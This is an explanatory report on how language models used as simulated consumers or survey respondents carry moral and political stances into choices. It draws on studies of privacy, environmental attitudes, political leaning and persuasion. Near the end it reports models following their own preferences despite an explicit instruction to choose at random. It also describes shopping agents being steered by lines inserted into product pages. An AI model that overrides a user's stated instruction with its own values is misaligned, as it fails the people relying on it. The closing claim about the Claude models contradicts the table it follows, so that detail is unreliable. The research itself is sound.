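# Moral and political stances in language models' consumer choices, and what they do to experiments

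## Language models as stand-in consumers, and what a valid experiment needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue a piece of writing by training on huge amounts of text. Since the early 2020s, researchers in marketing, economics and psychology have used them in place of survey respondents. The researcher describes a person, asks the model to answer as that person would, and records the reply as data. The model is then called a *simulated participant*, and the description is its *persona*. Researchers do this mostly because it is faster and cheaper than recruiting and paying people.

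In this report, *value spillover* means that a simulated participant brings a moral or political position into a choice when neither the task nor the persona called for it. For example, a model choosing between two household gadgets may object to surveillance even though neither the question nor the persona mentioned it. How much harm this does depends on what the experiment was supposed to measure.

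### How a simulated shopping study runs

In 2010 a Korean research group asked 52 people in their twenties to imagine a week's grocery shopping and choose among three brands of instant ramen under twelve different promotions. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ten language models in *Beyond Averages*. The 2010 group never released the participants' answers, so the models' training data is unlikely to include them.

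Each prompt described a persona copied from a real respondent, for instance a single 28-year-old man with no income who buys five packs a week and slightly dislikes adventure. It also gave the respondent's usual split among the brands, the three products with their prices (610, 590 and 570 won), and a promotion on one brand, such as a free third pack with two. The model could pick a brand or "no purchase", and it gave a number of packs. Because a model's output is partly random, the same prompt can produce different answers, so Moon and colleagues sampled repeatedly across the personas and compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the human ones.

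When asked whether to buy anything at all, four of the ten models answered "buy" under every promotion. Their purchase rate was still within five percentage points of the human rate, because the Korean respondents also bought nearly every time. But a model that always buys can't be used to compare how well promotions work, which was the purpose of the experiment. Buying noodles raised no moral question, but a model that always refused a product on principle would create the same problem, and the average purchase rate might again do little to reveal it.

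A model can also match human responses on one question without matching them on another. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's pattern of brand choices correlated closely with the human pattern (0.96), but its pattern for whether to buy was, if anything, opposite to the human one (−0.29).

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) gave the model no persona beyond "You, AI, are a customer". Their prompt named a grocery product and a price, and asked for "purchase" or "not purchase". They tested 40 everyday products at eleven prices each, from free to double the normal price. They asked GPT-4o mini about each combination 50 times and used the share of "purchase" answers as the probability of buying. Like an ordinary survey, each prompt showed one price without mentioning the others. About 1,000 Americans answered the same questions. They bought less as the price rose, while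 the simulated customers bought most in the middle of the range and less at both ends. Gui and Toubia attribute this difference to the fact that a human respondent has a budget and shopping habits before the experiment begins, whereas the prompt, including its price, creates the simulated customer.

### What the experiment measures

The feature that a researcher varies on purpose is the *manipulation*: the promotion in the noodle study, the price in the grocery one. In the simplest design there are two versions of the prompt. The treatment condition contains the feature and the *control condition* lacks it. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

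ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Y(1) is what a participant would do under treatment, Y(0) is what the same participant would do under control, and E is the average over all participants. For a purchase, Y is 1 if the participant buys and 0 if not. If 42 percent would buy under treatment and 30 percent under control, the effect is 12 percentage points.

Researchers can't observe how the same person would respond under both conditions of an experiment. Random assignment gets around this by making the groups alike on average, so each group shows how the other would have responded, on average, under the other condition. With a language model, a researcher can make a more direct comparison by running the same persona twice with one sentence changed. This works only if the model simulates the same person both times, and Gui and Toubia's result gives reason to doubt that it does.

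Two kinds of validity matter here, internal and external. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates them with a fictional laboratory that sends postcards to people due for jury service. Half the postcards are plain reminders and half warn of fines or prison. Turnout is 10 percent higher in the second group. *Internal validity* concerns whether the warnings caused that difference, or whether people who already meant to turn up happened to receive more of them. *External validity* concerns whether the result holds for other people and places. When the laboratory repeats the study in a richer county next door, the effect disappears. The paper also discusses *construct validity*, which concerns whether the researcher has correctly labelled the cause and the outcome. The warning postcards had more text,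 so perhaps their length raised turnout.

External validity matters more than usual in a simulation, because the sample includes none of the people the study is about. A model that matches human answers well overall can still misestimate a treatment effect, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. If a model understates purchases by five points in both conditions, the errors cancel when the conditions are compared. If it understates them by five points under control and fifteen under treatment, the measured effect is ten points too small. Even infrequent errors can bias the estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predictions that were right 90 percent of the time biased an estimate by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent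 of the time.

### An invented example: the doorbell

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a friend's recommendation makes people choose a video doorbell over a plain one. The persona is a 44-year-old bus driver, married, with two children and a terraced house. The shop sells a plain doorbell for $25 and a video doorbell for $60. The treatment prompt adds that a friend recommended the video doorbell last week. The control prompt instead adds a sentence of the same length about meeting a friend for lunch, so that length cannot explain a difference in choices. The researcher runs each version 200 times.

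A model playing a bus driver picks the video doorbell in 3 runs without a friend's recommendation and 4 runs with it, a difference of half a percentage point. When asked why it turns the doorbell down, the model answers that it will not put surveillance in its street. That objection settled the choice before the recommendation could matter, and nothing in the bus driver's persona called for it. From the measured effect alone, the researcher might wrongly conclude that a friend's recommendation does not sell doorbells.

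The experiment is internally valid. The recommendation had almost no effect on these simulated buyers, and a second run would probably confirm that. The mistake is generalizing from simulated bus drivers to real ones. Construct validity is also a problem, because the outcome was supposed to measure taste in doorbells and instead measures an opinion about surveillance.

Some real people refuse video doorbells for exactly this reason, so a single refusal in this example proves nothing. Refusal in 98 percent of runs would be an error if real bus drivers refuse much less often, and only data from people can show whether they do.

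### When the stance is an error and when it is a finding

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of simulated participants. Researchers who want to learn about people must show that the model's answers match human ones, and a stance that the model has and people lack is an error. For those studying how AI systems behave, differences from human behavior are informative too.

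When language models stand in for consumers, the tolerable amount of error depends on the claim. Hullman and colleagues see a place for simulation in exploratory work, such as spotting a confusing question or choosing which design to try on people first. Confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance, needs guarantees that resemblance to human responses can't give on its own. Statistical calibration against a human sample is one way to get them. Hullman and colleagues report that when Cui and colleagues replicated 156 experiments with language models, the models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

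The second use has a practical side, because models now shop for their users. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a conceptual paper without new experiments, describes this as delegation in which the model's choices reflect its developer's design decisions as well as what the user wants. If such a model avoids cameras, it affects what people buy, which matters both to companies that make video doorbells and to customers who want one.

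*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind among the studies here, with more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. Its software, ABxLab, changes an online shop's product pages before the model reads them. The model opens two pages from the same category and puts one item in the cart. In every condition except the control, ABxLab adds a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the two pages. Cherep and colleagues also gave 30 people the same choices.

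The added lines raised a product's chance of selection by 9.9 percentage points among the people, and by as much as 37 points in one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are much more suggestible than people, but their own table shows that nine of the 17 models responded less to the added lines than the people did when the original product pairs were used.

Part of the reason seems to be that another factor had already determined the choice. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it saw first, a bias of 89 points, and the added line changed its choices by only half a point. On pairs with equal ratings but different prices, OpenAI's o3 favored the cheaper product by 83 points, and the added line changed its choices by 19. When Cherep and colleagues made the prices equal on the same pairs, the effect of the line rose to 48 points. The model's preference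 for the cheaper product had hidden most of its susceptibility to the line.

User profiles had a similar effect. The added lines had almost no influence after the statement "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts". When the profile said the opposite, the models almost always followed them. Cherep and colleagues compare the profiles to switches. This was not spillover, because the profiles asked for the behavior, and none of these trials concerned a moral position. Still, they suggest that a firm moral objection, if a model brought one to the experiment, would also override the influence of the added lines. A researcher studying the model itself could report the objection as a finding, but the experiment would still not show how recommendations affect choices.

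It is unclear how far the exact figures apply to ordinary shopping. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice between two closely matched products, with text as the only cue, isolates each influence but is less realistic.

### Why researchers choose neutral products

Researchers use products such as doorbells, noodles and soft drinks in experiments because they are ordinary. *Norms for 150 consumer products* notes that participants relate easily to everyday products. Researchers can also pretest these products or look up published ratings to control their materials. A *neutral choice task* is a low-stakes choice of this sort that the researcher intends to carry no moral or political meaning.

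Geuens and De Pelsmacker (2017), in *Planning and conducting experimental advertising research and questionnaire design*, advise changing only the element under test. They also advise using an invented brand when the research question isn't about the brand, because people already have feelings about real ones. They add that using the same real brand in every condition should keep the comparison fair, but may distort the size of the effects. A model's dislike of cameras resembles such a brand attitude, but an invented brand name doesn't remove it because the dislike applies to the whole category.

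Experimental economists went further and removed the product altogether. Vernon Smith argued in 1976 that even naming the traded good, for example as "wheat", could weaken the experimenter's control over how participants value it. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, thinks the profession took this too far. He discusses a logic puzzle that about 20 percent of people solved when it used abstract cards and about 60 percent solved when it was a story about the drinking age in a bar, so abstract wording can itself confuse participants. He also cites Harrison and Rutström's argument that people bring context into the laboratory however abstract the instructions are. Models may also bring context to a task that the researcher meant to be neutral.

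To show that value spillover has damaged an experiment, researchers therefore need several pieces of evidence. The stance has to appear across many runs, so a single refusal is not enough. The model's stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The stance also has to be uncalled for, meaning that the persona doesn't include it, the task doesn't raise it, and the model expresses it more often than people who face the same choice. Finally, researchers have to compare the measured effect with and without the stance to show that the stance changes it, since a model might object to video doorbells and still respond to a friend's advice as much as people do. Showing that the stance was uncalled for is the hardest part, because many of the relevant experiments ask directly about privacy,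 politics or the environment.

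## How simulated consumers differ from people on privacy, technology and the environment

In November 2022, Brits and Jonker asked 2,465 people in the Netherlands how useful they found mobile payment apps and how much they feared misuse of their data. In December 2024, Takahashi and Park put the same questions 10,000 times to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT (*Generative AI for surveys on payment apps*, Bank for International Settlements working paper, 2026). Their results therefore describe a model that is now two years old. GPT-4o's training data at the time ended a month before Brits and Jonker published their results, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them.

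### Payment apps and privacy

Each prompt gave an age range and specified whether the respondent used a payment app. The model had to choose a gender and an age within that range, invent a matching persona living in the Netherlands, and fill in the questionnaire as that person, giving only numbers. Takahashi and Park set the ages and the share of app users to match the Dutch sample.

The questionnaire yields two scores, both running from 1 to 5. The benefit score averages three answers, on whether the app is useful, easy and enjoyable. The risk score covers seven kinds of misuse, such as a company secretly selling personal data. For each one, the respondent rates how threatening it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen within a year (likelihood):

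risk score = (1/7) × Σ (severity + likelihood) / 2

Respondents' answers to three further statements place them in groups that Alan Westin first proposed in the late 1970s. The statements are that citizens have lost all control over how companies use their personal information, that most businesses handle this information properly, and that existing laws protect it reasonably well. *Privacy fundamentalists* agree with the first statement and disagree with the other two. The *privacy unconcerned* do the reverse. In both groups, the answer to one of the last two statements may be neutral. Everyone else is a *privacy pragmatist*.

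| | Fundamentalists | Pragmatists | Unconcerned | Mean risk score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch survey | 29.4% | 62.0% | 8.6% | 3.41 (0.74) |
| GPT-4o, basic persona | 39.6% | 60.4% | 0.04% | 3.97 (0.29) |
| GPT-4o, income and education added | 61.0% | 38.9% | 0.04% | 4.01 (0.28) |
| GPT-4o, basic persona living in the US | 73.0% | 25.8% | 1.2% | not given |
| GPT-4o, privacy type written into the persona | 30.2% | 59.2% | 10.6% | 3.80 (0.87) |
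| GPT-4, basic persona | 49.5% | 48.6% | 1.9% | 3.69 (0.49) |

The Dutch percentages refer to 2,840 observations, because some respondents used more than one app. (Takahashi and Park's text gives 8.4 percent for the Dutch unconcerned, but 244 of 2,840 is 8.6 percent.)

With the basic persona, the simulated respondents worried more than the real ones. Only 4 in 10,000 simulated respondents were unconcerned, and the simulated mean risk score was 0.56 points higher, or about three quarters of the standard deviation among the Dutch respondents. The surplus of fundamentalists explains little of this difference, because the simulated mean would still have been about 3.92 if the three groups had occurred in the Dutch proportions. Even the simulated pragmatists, at 3.90, scored higher on risk than the real fundamentalists, at 3.76.

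The simulated answers also varied much less. No simulated respondent had a risk score below 2.71, while Dutch scores went down to 1. Takahashi and Park raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.6 to 1.4. The standard deviation of the risk score rose only from 0.27 to 0.33.

GPT-4o reproduced some human patterns without being told to. Its simulated app users saw more benefits and fewer risks than its non-users, and its privacy fundamentalists saw fewer benefits than its pragmatists. Takahashi and Park count this in the model's favor, and it suggests that simulation could help with drafting a survey. But attitudes and behavior were too closely linked in the simulation. In the Dutch survey, 32 percent of privacy fundamentalists used a payment app, compared with 10.7 percent of the simulated ones.

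Because the prompt specified whether each persona used an app, users and non-users should be compared separately. The figures imply that about 54 percent of the simulated non-users were fundamentalists, compared with 31 percent of the real ones. Among users, the shares were 12 percent for simulated people and 27 percent for real people. So GPT-4o often gave a persona a strong distrust of data collection when the prompt gave only the person's age, gender and country and said that they didn't use an app. Real people may have other reasons for not using one, such as being happy with a bank card.

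### How the persona changed the result

Takahashi and Park added an income bracket and an education level to the persona to see whether more detail would produce more varied answers. The spread stayed almost the same, but the share of privacy fundamentalists, one of the Westin groups, rose from 39.6 to 61 percent. They describe the distribution as similar to the earlier one, which is true of the risk score (4.01 against 3.97) but not of the Westin groups.

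The way respondents are assigned to groups probably explains the difference. Someone who agrees that citizens have lost control is classed as a fundamentalist or a pragmatist depending on whether their other two answers are 2, 3 or 4. When thousands of simulated answers are close together, a small shift can move many of them across the cutoff. The risk score has no cutoff, so it is the steadier measure of how far the model differs from people.

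Changing the country from the Netherlands to the United States had a larger effect, nearly doubling the share of fundamentalists among the simulated respondents to 73 percent. Takahashi and Park found this surprising, because other surveys show that Dutch people are less willing to share data than Americans. Their conclusion that the bias doesn't seem to depend on the country is too strong, given how much the share changed, but the result does make it unlikely that GPT-4o was merely exaggerating a Dutch trait. A researcher comparing the two countries with simulated respondents would also have ranked them in the wrong order.

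In 1,000 responses to the basic prompt, the older GPT-4 produced more fundamentalists than GPT-4o but a lower mean risk score, so which model's responses appear to show more concern depends on the measure.

In another version, Takahashi and Park included a privacy type in each persona, in roughly the Dutch proportions. A fundamentalist's prompt, for example, said that the person did not believe personal data were in safe hands once shared. This brought the mean benefit score to 3.24, compared with the Dutch 3.25, and made the risk scores vary slightly more than in the real survey.

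However, the simulation exaggerated the differences between types. Simulated fundamentalists averaged 4.67 on risk and the simulated unconcerned 1.70, a gap of almost 3 points, compared with 0.79 among Dutch respondents. Simulated answers within each type were still nearly uniform, so the overall spread came from differences between types.

The label also overrode other information in the persona. In the Dutch survey, 10 percent of app users saw high risk and low benefit in the app, which the privacy literature calls paradoxical because they use it anyway. No simulated user held this view with the basic persona, but 28.5 percent did when the label was added, because personas labelled as fundamentalists disliked the app even when they were described as using it.

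These differences are large, but they don't show value spillover, because the task itself called for an opinion on privacy. The questionnaire asked about data misuse fourteen times, seven times for severity and seven for likelihood. The survey does show that GPT-4o's opinion didn't match people's. Takahashi and Park suspect that *post-training*, the training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant, caused the mismatch, but they had no way to test this.

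### Worry on a questionnaire and decisions about data

Cheng and Wang (2025), in *(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?*, compared language models with human participants and found that the models often expressed more concern about privacy but shared more information in realistic scenarios. People show a similar gap between what they say about privacy and what they do, known as the privacy paradox.

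If the same holds for shopping, the payment-app result could mislead anyone who used it to predict purchases. A model that calls data collection very threatening might still put the video doorbell in its cart. Takahashi and Park's basic persona showed almost no paradoxical behavior, but their prompt fixed the behavior, and the model only had to supply attitudes that fitted it. A model that has to choose whether to share data has no given behavior to match. The data-sharing scenarios were still about privacy, so they don't show what a model does when nobody has raised the subject.

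Newer models also have trouble predicting what particular people will do with their data. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine models against the answers of 1,000 real participants from five published studies of chatbots and AI agents. The models received some combination of each person's demographics, experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes, then answered the same questions as that person, such as how often they share their name or phone number with a chatbot. Most answers were on four- or five-point scales, where only an exact match counted as correct.

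The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4 percent of the answers, compared with 20 percent for random guessing on a five-point scale. Larger models and longer reasoning brought negligible gains, and the models did worst on people with a lot of AI experience. People's stated attitudes were often not the best guide to what they did, as one would expect from the privacy paradox. Recent models still make many mistakes about privacy decisions, but the match rate doesn't show whether they were too cautious or too relaxed, so it can't confirm that the excess worry of 2024 has lasted into 2026. On SP-ABCBench, another 2026 test, models scored 50 to 64 percent on average for resemblance to whole populations.

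Models predict a person's privacy choices more accurately when they are given better information about that person. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, had a model condense someone's earlier privacy answers into a short written persona and then predict that person's other answers. Accuracy reached 87 percent on one of five datasets. Across the datasets, it was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than when the model had no information about the person. This suggests that some of the error comes from models filling gaps in the persona with their own defaults.

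### Environmental attitudes

On average, models express greener attitudes than people, but the difference is fairly modest. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models 17 questions from a national German survey that 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Seven questions measured emotional concern about the environment and ten measured how people think about environmental problems. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both measures and four scored below it on both.

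Twenty-two of the 31 models were nevertheless within one standard deviation of the German average, so many Germans hold similar views. This small difference matters more in a simulated survey than when someone asks a chatbot for one opinion, because the same model supplies hundreds of respondents and may give them all a similar, slightly greener outlook.

The models were less green on carbon pricing. Most put the proper price of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide between 50 and 200 euros, well below the German Environment Agency's estimate of 300 euros in damage. The models' answers also shifted toward the views of any role they were assigned and of users who described themselves in the prompt. The models had no persona in the main comparison, so the results describe their default answers rather than those of simulated consumers.

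Models gave similarly favorable answers to questions about business ethics. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (August 2025), in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, gave five models two standard questionnaires 100 times each. The models' average ratings for the importance of working with suppliers and customers to reduce environmental impact ranged from 5.44 to 6.98 out of 7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average, with almost no variation between runs. The study reports no average human ratings, so it doesn't establish whether the models' strong approval exceeds that of managers or consumers.

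Some of that approval may also reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. Llama 3.3 gave the maximum score of 9 to the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do, but it also gave 7.43 to "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters". DeepSeek V3 also endorsed both statements. Ontrup and colleagues see a more traditional, shareholder-focused view in the second answer, but a tendency to agree could explain it too. Claude, GPT-4o and Mistral rejected the statement about stockholders, so their answers look more like a consistent position.

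The persona had a strong effect here too. The model became more skeptical that social responsibility and profit go together when the prompt made it an employee of a competitive, results-driven company. So even if a model approves of green business by default, some of its simulated participants may not.

### Choosing a heating system

Choosing between priced options is closer to a consumer experiment than giving an opinion is. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 561 people in the UK imagined that their gas boiler had broken beyond repair. They could choose a new gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler or a heat pump. A second task offered no energy-efficiency retrofit, a minor one or a major one. Each person made six choices per task, and Wang and colleagues asked four models to predict the sixth.

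Of the 561 people, 173 chose the gas boiler and 236 chose no retrofit. The models almost never did, unless the prompt included the person's first five choices, and for some of them not even then:

| | Gas boiler, default prompt | Gas boiler, earlier choices included | No retrofit, default prompt | No retrofit, earlier choices included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 121 | 5 | 199 |
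| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 16 | 83 | 21 | 58 |
| Mistral (7B) | 50 | 55 | 6 | 0 |

These models are now several generations old, and Wang and colleagues noted at the time that most weren't the latest, so the counts are best treated as historical. They still show how large such a gap can be, since a market researcher relying on GPT-3.5 would have concluded that nobody in Britain wanted another gas boiler.

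Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give the answer that looks good rather than the typical or true one. They add that people also show this bias in surveys. If the 561 respondents overstated how green their purchases would be, the models' answers were even further from real purchases than the table shows.

A simple comparison of costs and savings could also explain the retrofit results. In one example that Wang and colleagues print, a minor retrofit costs £250, takes a day and saves £30 a month, while a major one costs £41,000 and takes 36 years to pay for itself. On its default prompt, DeepSeek-R1 chose the minor retrofit 556 times out of 561 and never chose the major one, whereas 44 people did. A model acting on green principles would probably have chosen some major retrofits.

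The dislike of gas boilers is harder to explain by cost alone, although running costs may have contributed. In another printed example, the gas boiler costs £3,600 a year to run and the heat pump £1,680, but the heat pump costs £13,400 more to install. The dislike was not universal either. When the prompt described the household's income, education and home, Mistral chose the gas boiler 207 times, more often than people did.

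Telling the models about a person's values did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1 still chose only 10 gas boilers when the prompt included the respondent's own statements about nature, ambition and enjoyment. Including the person's earlier choices helped far more, as earlier privacy answers did in the study by Fawaz and colleagues.

This consumer choice was not neutral, because the prompt listed each heating system's yearly carbon dioxide emissions and translated them into flights from London to Glasgow. A respondent who cared about the climate had good reason to consider the emissions.

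### Ordinary products and customers who keep talking

Simulated consumers come much closer to people on some ordinary products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal-care products. The researchers, who work at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the respondents' demographic details and asked how likely each simulated person was to buy the product.

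When the models had to answer with a number from 1 to 5, they mostly chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues then let the models answer in a short text. A second program compared this text with reference statements for each rating and converted it into a probability for each one. GPT-4o's similarity to the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.26 to 0.88.

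The simulated consumers also ranked products much as people did. People's rankings vary too, so Maier and colleagues split the human respondents in half and measured how closely the two halves agreed on which products they preferred. The simulated consumers' agreement with people was about 90 percent as high. Maier and colleagues weren't looking for moral objections, but a model that rejected a whole kind of product on principle could hardly have matched people this well.

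The payment-app survey also required answers as numbers alone, which may account for part of GPT-4o's narrow spread. The format explains the simulated respondents' excess worry less well, because in Maier and colleagues' study it pulled answers toward the middle of the scale, while the simulated Dutch risk scores clustered around 4.

As in the ramen study, a close overall match could hide a failure. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details, Gemini's distribution of ratings resembled the human one even more closely (0.91), but its ranking of the products became much worse. It rated nearly every product highly, so its ratings gave little indication of which ones people would prefer.

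A model's low valuation of technology does not necessarily reflect a moral position. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 valued extra storage and memory at 64 to 90 percent of what people would pay. These features raise no obvious ethical question, so a model can undervalue a product for reasons unrelated to distrust.

Simulated customers can also be too agreeable. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. A payment followed in 793 of them. Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at several points each and asked a model to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale of how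 close the customer seemed to buying.

The simulated messages were on average 0.40 steps too eager for customers who never paid, but only 0.09 steps too eager for those who eventually did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of their messages and weighed up the offer in 21.9 percent, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5 percent and weighed up the offer in 40.1 percent. For example, one simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had written "Busy".

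The simulated customers were more willing than real ones to stay in the conversation, but the same share of each group, 4.3 percent, seemed about to pay. After a sales pitch, 75 percent of simulated customers weighed up the offer, compared with 45 percent of real ones, so a persuasion experiment using simulated customers would make the pitch look more effective than it was.

Chen also told the model that the customer might be impatient or uninterested. The error for non-buyers fell to 0.10 steps, but simulated buyers became 0.19 steps too reluctant. The instruction increased resistance whether or not the real customer had bought. DeepSeek, a second model family, showed the same pattern as the first under the original prompt. The evidence comes from one unusual service, and a language model assigned the labels, so the exact sizes of the errors may not carry over to shopping.

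These conversations show a default that makes simulated shoppers less likely to refuse, although no moral position was involved. A simulated shopper may both object to surveillance and tend to go along with the seller, and neither an attitude survey nor a sales conversation alone can show which tendency will determine a given choice.

### Choices where nobody raises the subject

The Dutch survey covered data misuse, the German one covered the environment, and the British one showed emissions next to prices. These surveys show that a model's attitudes can differ from those of the people it stands in for, but not that those attitudes affect its choice between two doorbells.

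A direct test would offer people and current models the same everyday choice, such as an ordinary or a smart thermostat, without mentioning privacy. It would then compare how often each group refuses the smart one. No such comparison with 2026 models appears to exist for smart-home devices, electric cars or green products. For cars, the nearest recent work is *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates how German support for phasing out new combustion-engine cars changes over time. It covers opinions about a policy rather than choices of car, and its personas already include each respondent's political orientation and climate attitudes.

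## How a model's own values enter a role it is playing

In the doorbell example, the persona didn't include a view on surveillance, so the bus driver's objection came from the model. People who write about doorbell cameras often write about privacy, so a model that learns to predict text probably learns to connect the two. Post-training then rewards some answers over others, possibly the more cautious ones. When the persona doesn't settle a question, the model gives the answer its training has made most likely.

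No published experiment appears to have tested this whole route for doorbells, but researchers have tested parts of it for politics, leisure activities and shopping.

Two errors could lead a model playing a bus driver to object to cameras. The model may act on a preference of its own, which is *value leakage* if it goes against the user's stated or implied wishes. Or it may overestimate how many bus drivers dislike cameras. Both errors lead to value spillover, and the answers alone don't show which one happened.

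### Political leanings before and after post-training

Political surveys offer the clearest evidence about which stage of training produces a model's positions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 41 models 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans. Each model had to pretend to be a US voter and support or oppose each policy. On the resulting scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. All 41 models fell on the Democratic side, and some, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a 2026 model, was among the least liberal but still to the left of the average woman in the survey.

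Aldahoul and colleagues then compared three models with their *base* versions, which had learned to predict text but had not gone through post-training. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored within about a point of voters who lean toward neither party, while that of Llama 3.1 70B was already moderately liberal at −1.73. After post-training, all three models scored around −2.75, close to strong Democrats. Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The 2024 edition of the survey gave a similar result. Post-training seems to have produced most of the liberal leaning in Qwen and Falcon and added to it in Llama.

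The base models' scores need careful interpretation, because a model can score near the center without holding moderate views. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever answer came first. They checked the other three by swapping the order of the answers, and at least 85 percent of each model's usual answers stayed the same. But a model that supported every proposal would also pass this check, and it could score near the center if the survey mixed liberal and conservative proposals.

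Post-training also made the answers more consistent with one another. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were no more consistent than the median voter, while the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. If a researcher uses a post-trained model to simulate ordinary people, the simulated opinions on separate issues may be more consistent than those of real people.

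The wording of the prompt explains less of the leaning. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction several times and also stopped asking the models to pretend to be voters. Agreement with the original answers stayed at about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They call the positions "essentially invariant", which slightly overstates the result, because for a model that splits its answers evenly between support and opposition, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15 percent of the answers changed.

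The role matters too. When the models played members of Congress voting on real bills, their positions spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. The questions were also different, so the role may not explain all of the spread. Aldahoul and colleagues describe their scores as positions a model expresses in a given role, and they don't claim that a model has one fixed ideology.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' scores on a political test depend on how the test is given. They used the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements that produces an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to 10. They gave it to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model and persona, they sampled 300 combinations of language,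 wording, answer format and other features.

Some of the models' apparent political leanings came from the test itself. A model that always picked the first answer would score +4.36 on the social scale, which is fairly authoritarian, whatever the statements said. After Debevc and colleagues averaged out such effects, the larger models leaned left and libertarian. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the center, but its answers leaned in no consistent direction, so its score doesn't show that it is moderate. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

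A centrist persona made Gemma 3 27B's economic answers milder but only slightly less likely to lean left. With no persona, 71 percent of the answers leaned left and 61 percent were strong ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree"). With the centrist persona, 21 percent were strong, but 64 percent still leaned left. A researcher who asks for a moderate consumer might therefore get a milder version of the model's usual opinions.

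Personas with a definite position had far more effect. Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 on the economic scale to +6.94 as a believer in free markets and −7.42 as a Marxist. When the persona was both left-wing and authoritarian, 74 percent of the models' economic answers moved left as requested (leaving out the smallest model), but only 48 percent of their social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction. Debevc and colleagues could not tell whether training text, safety training or the test's own assumptions caused this.

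### Picking an activity at random

These surveys asked directly about politics. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of a low-stakes choice. They told models to choose at random between two weekend activities, so any influence of the models' own tastes went against an explicit instruction.

Betley and colleagues listed 100 things that a group of friends could legally do around Los Angeles. Many were ordinary, such as visiting Griffith Observatory or eating ramen. Others were contentious, including bear hunting, a Trump rally and a march to defund the police. Each model rated every activity 20 times, from 0 to 100, according to its own preference. Then, in separate conversations, it played tiebreaker for friends who couldn't decide between two of the activities. One version of the request ended, "Don't factor in any preferences, just random."

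Each model received 10,000 such pairs, so each activity came up about 200 times. An unbiased model would choose well-liked and disliked activities about equally often, so the correlation between ratings and choices would be about zero. Betley and colleagues also ran versions in which the model could read a computer clock or flip a virtual coin.

| Model (reasoning setting) | No tool | Clock | Coin |
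|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extra high) | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Without a tool, all of these models tended to pick what they liked, though the two Claude models showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting. With the coin, none of the correlations differed clearly from zero.

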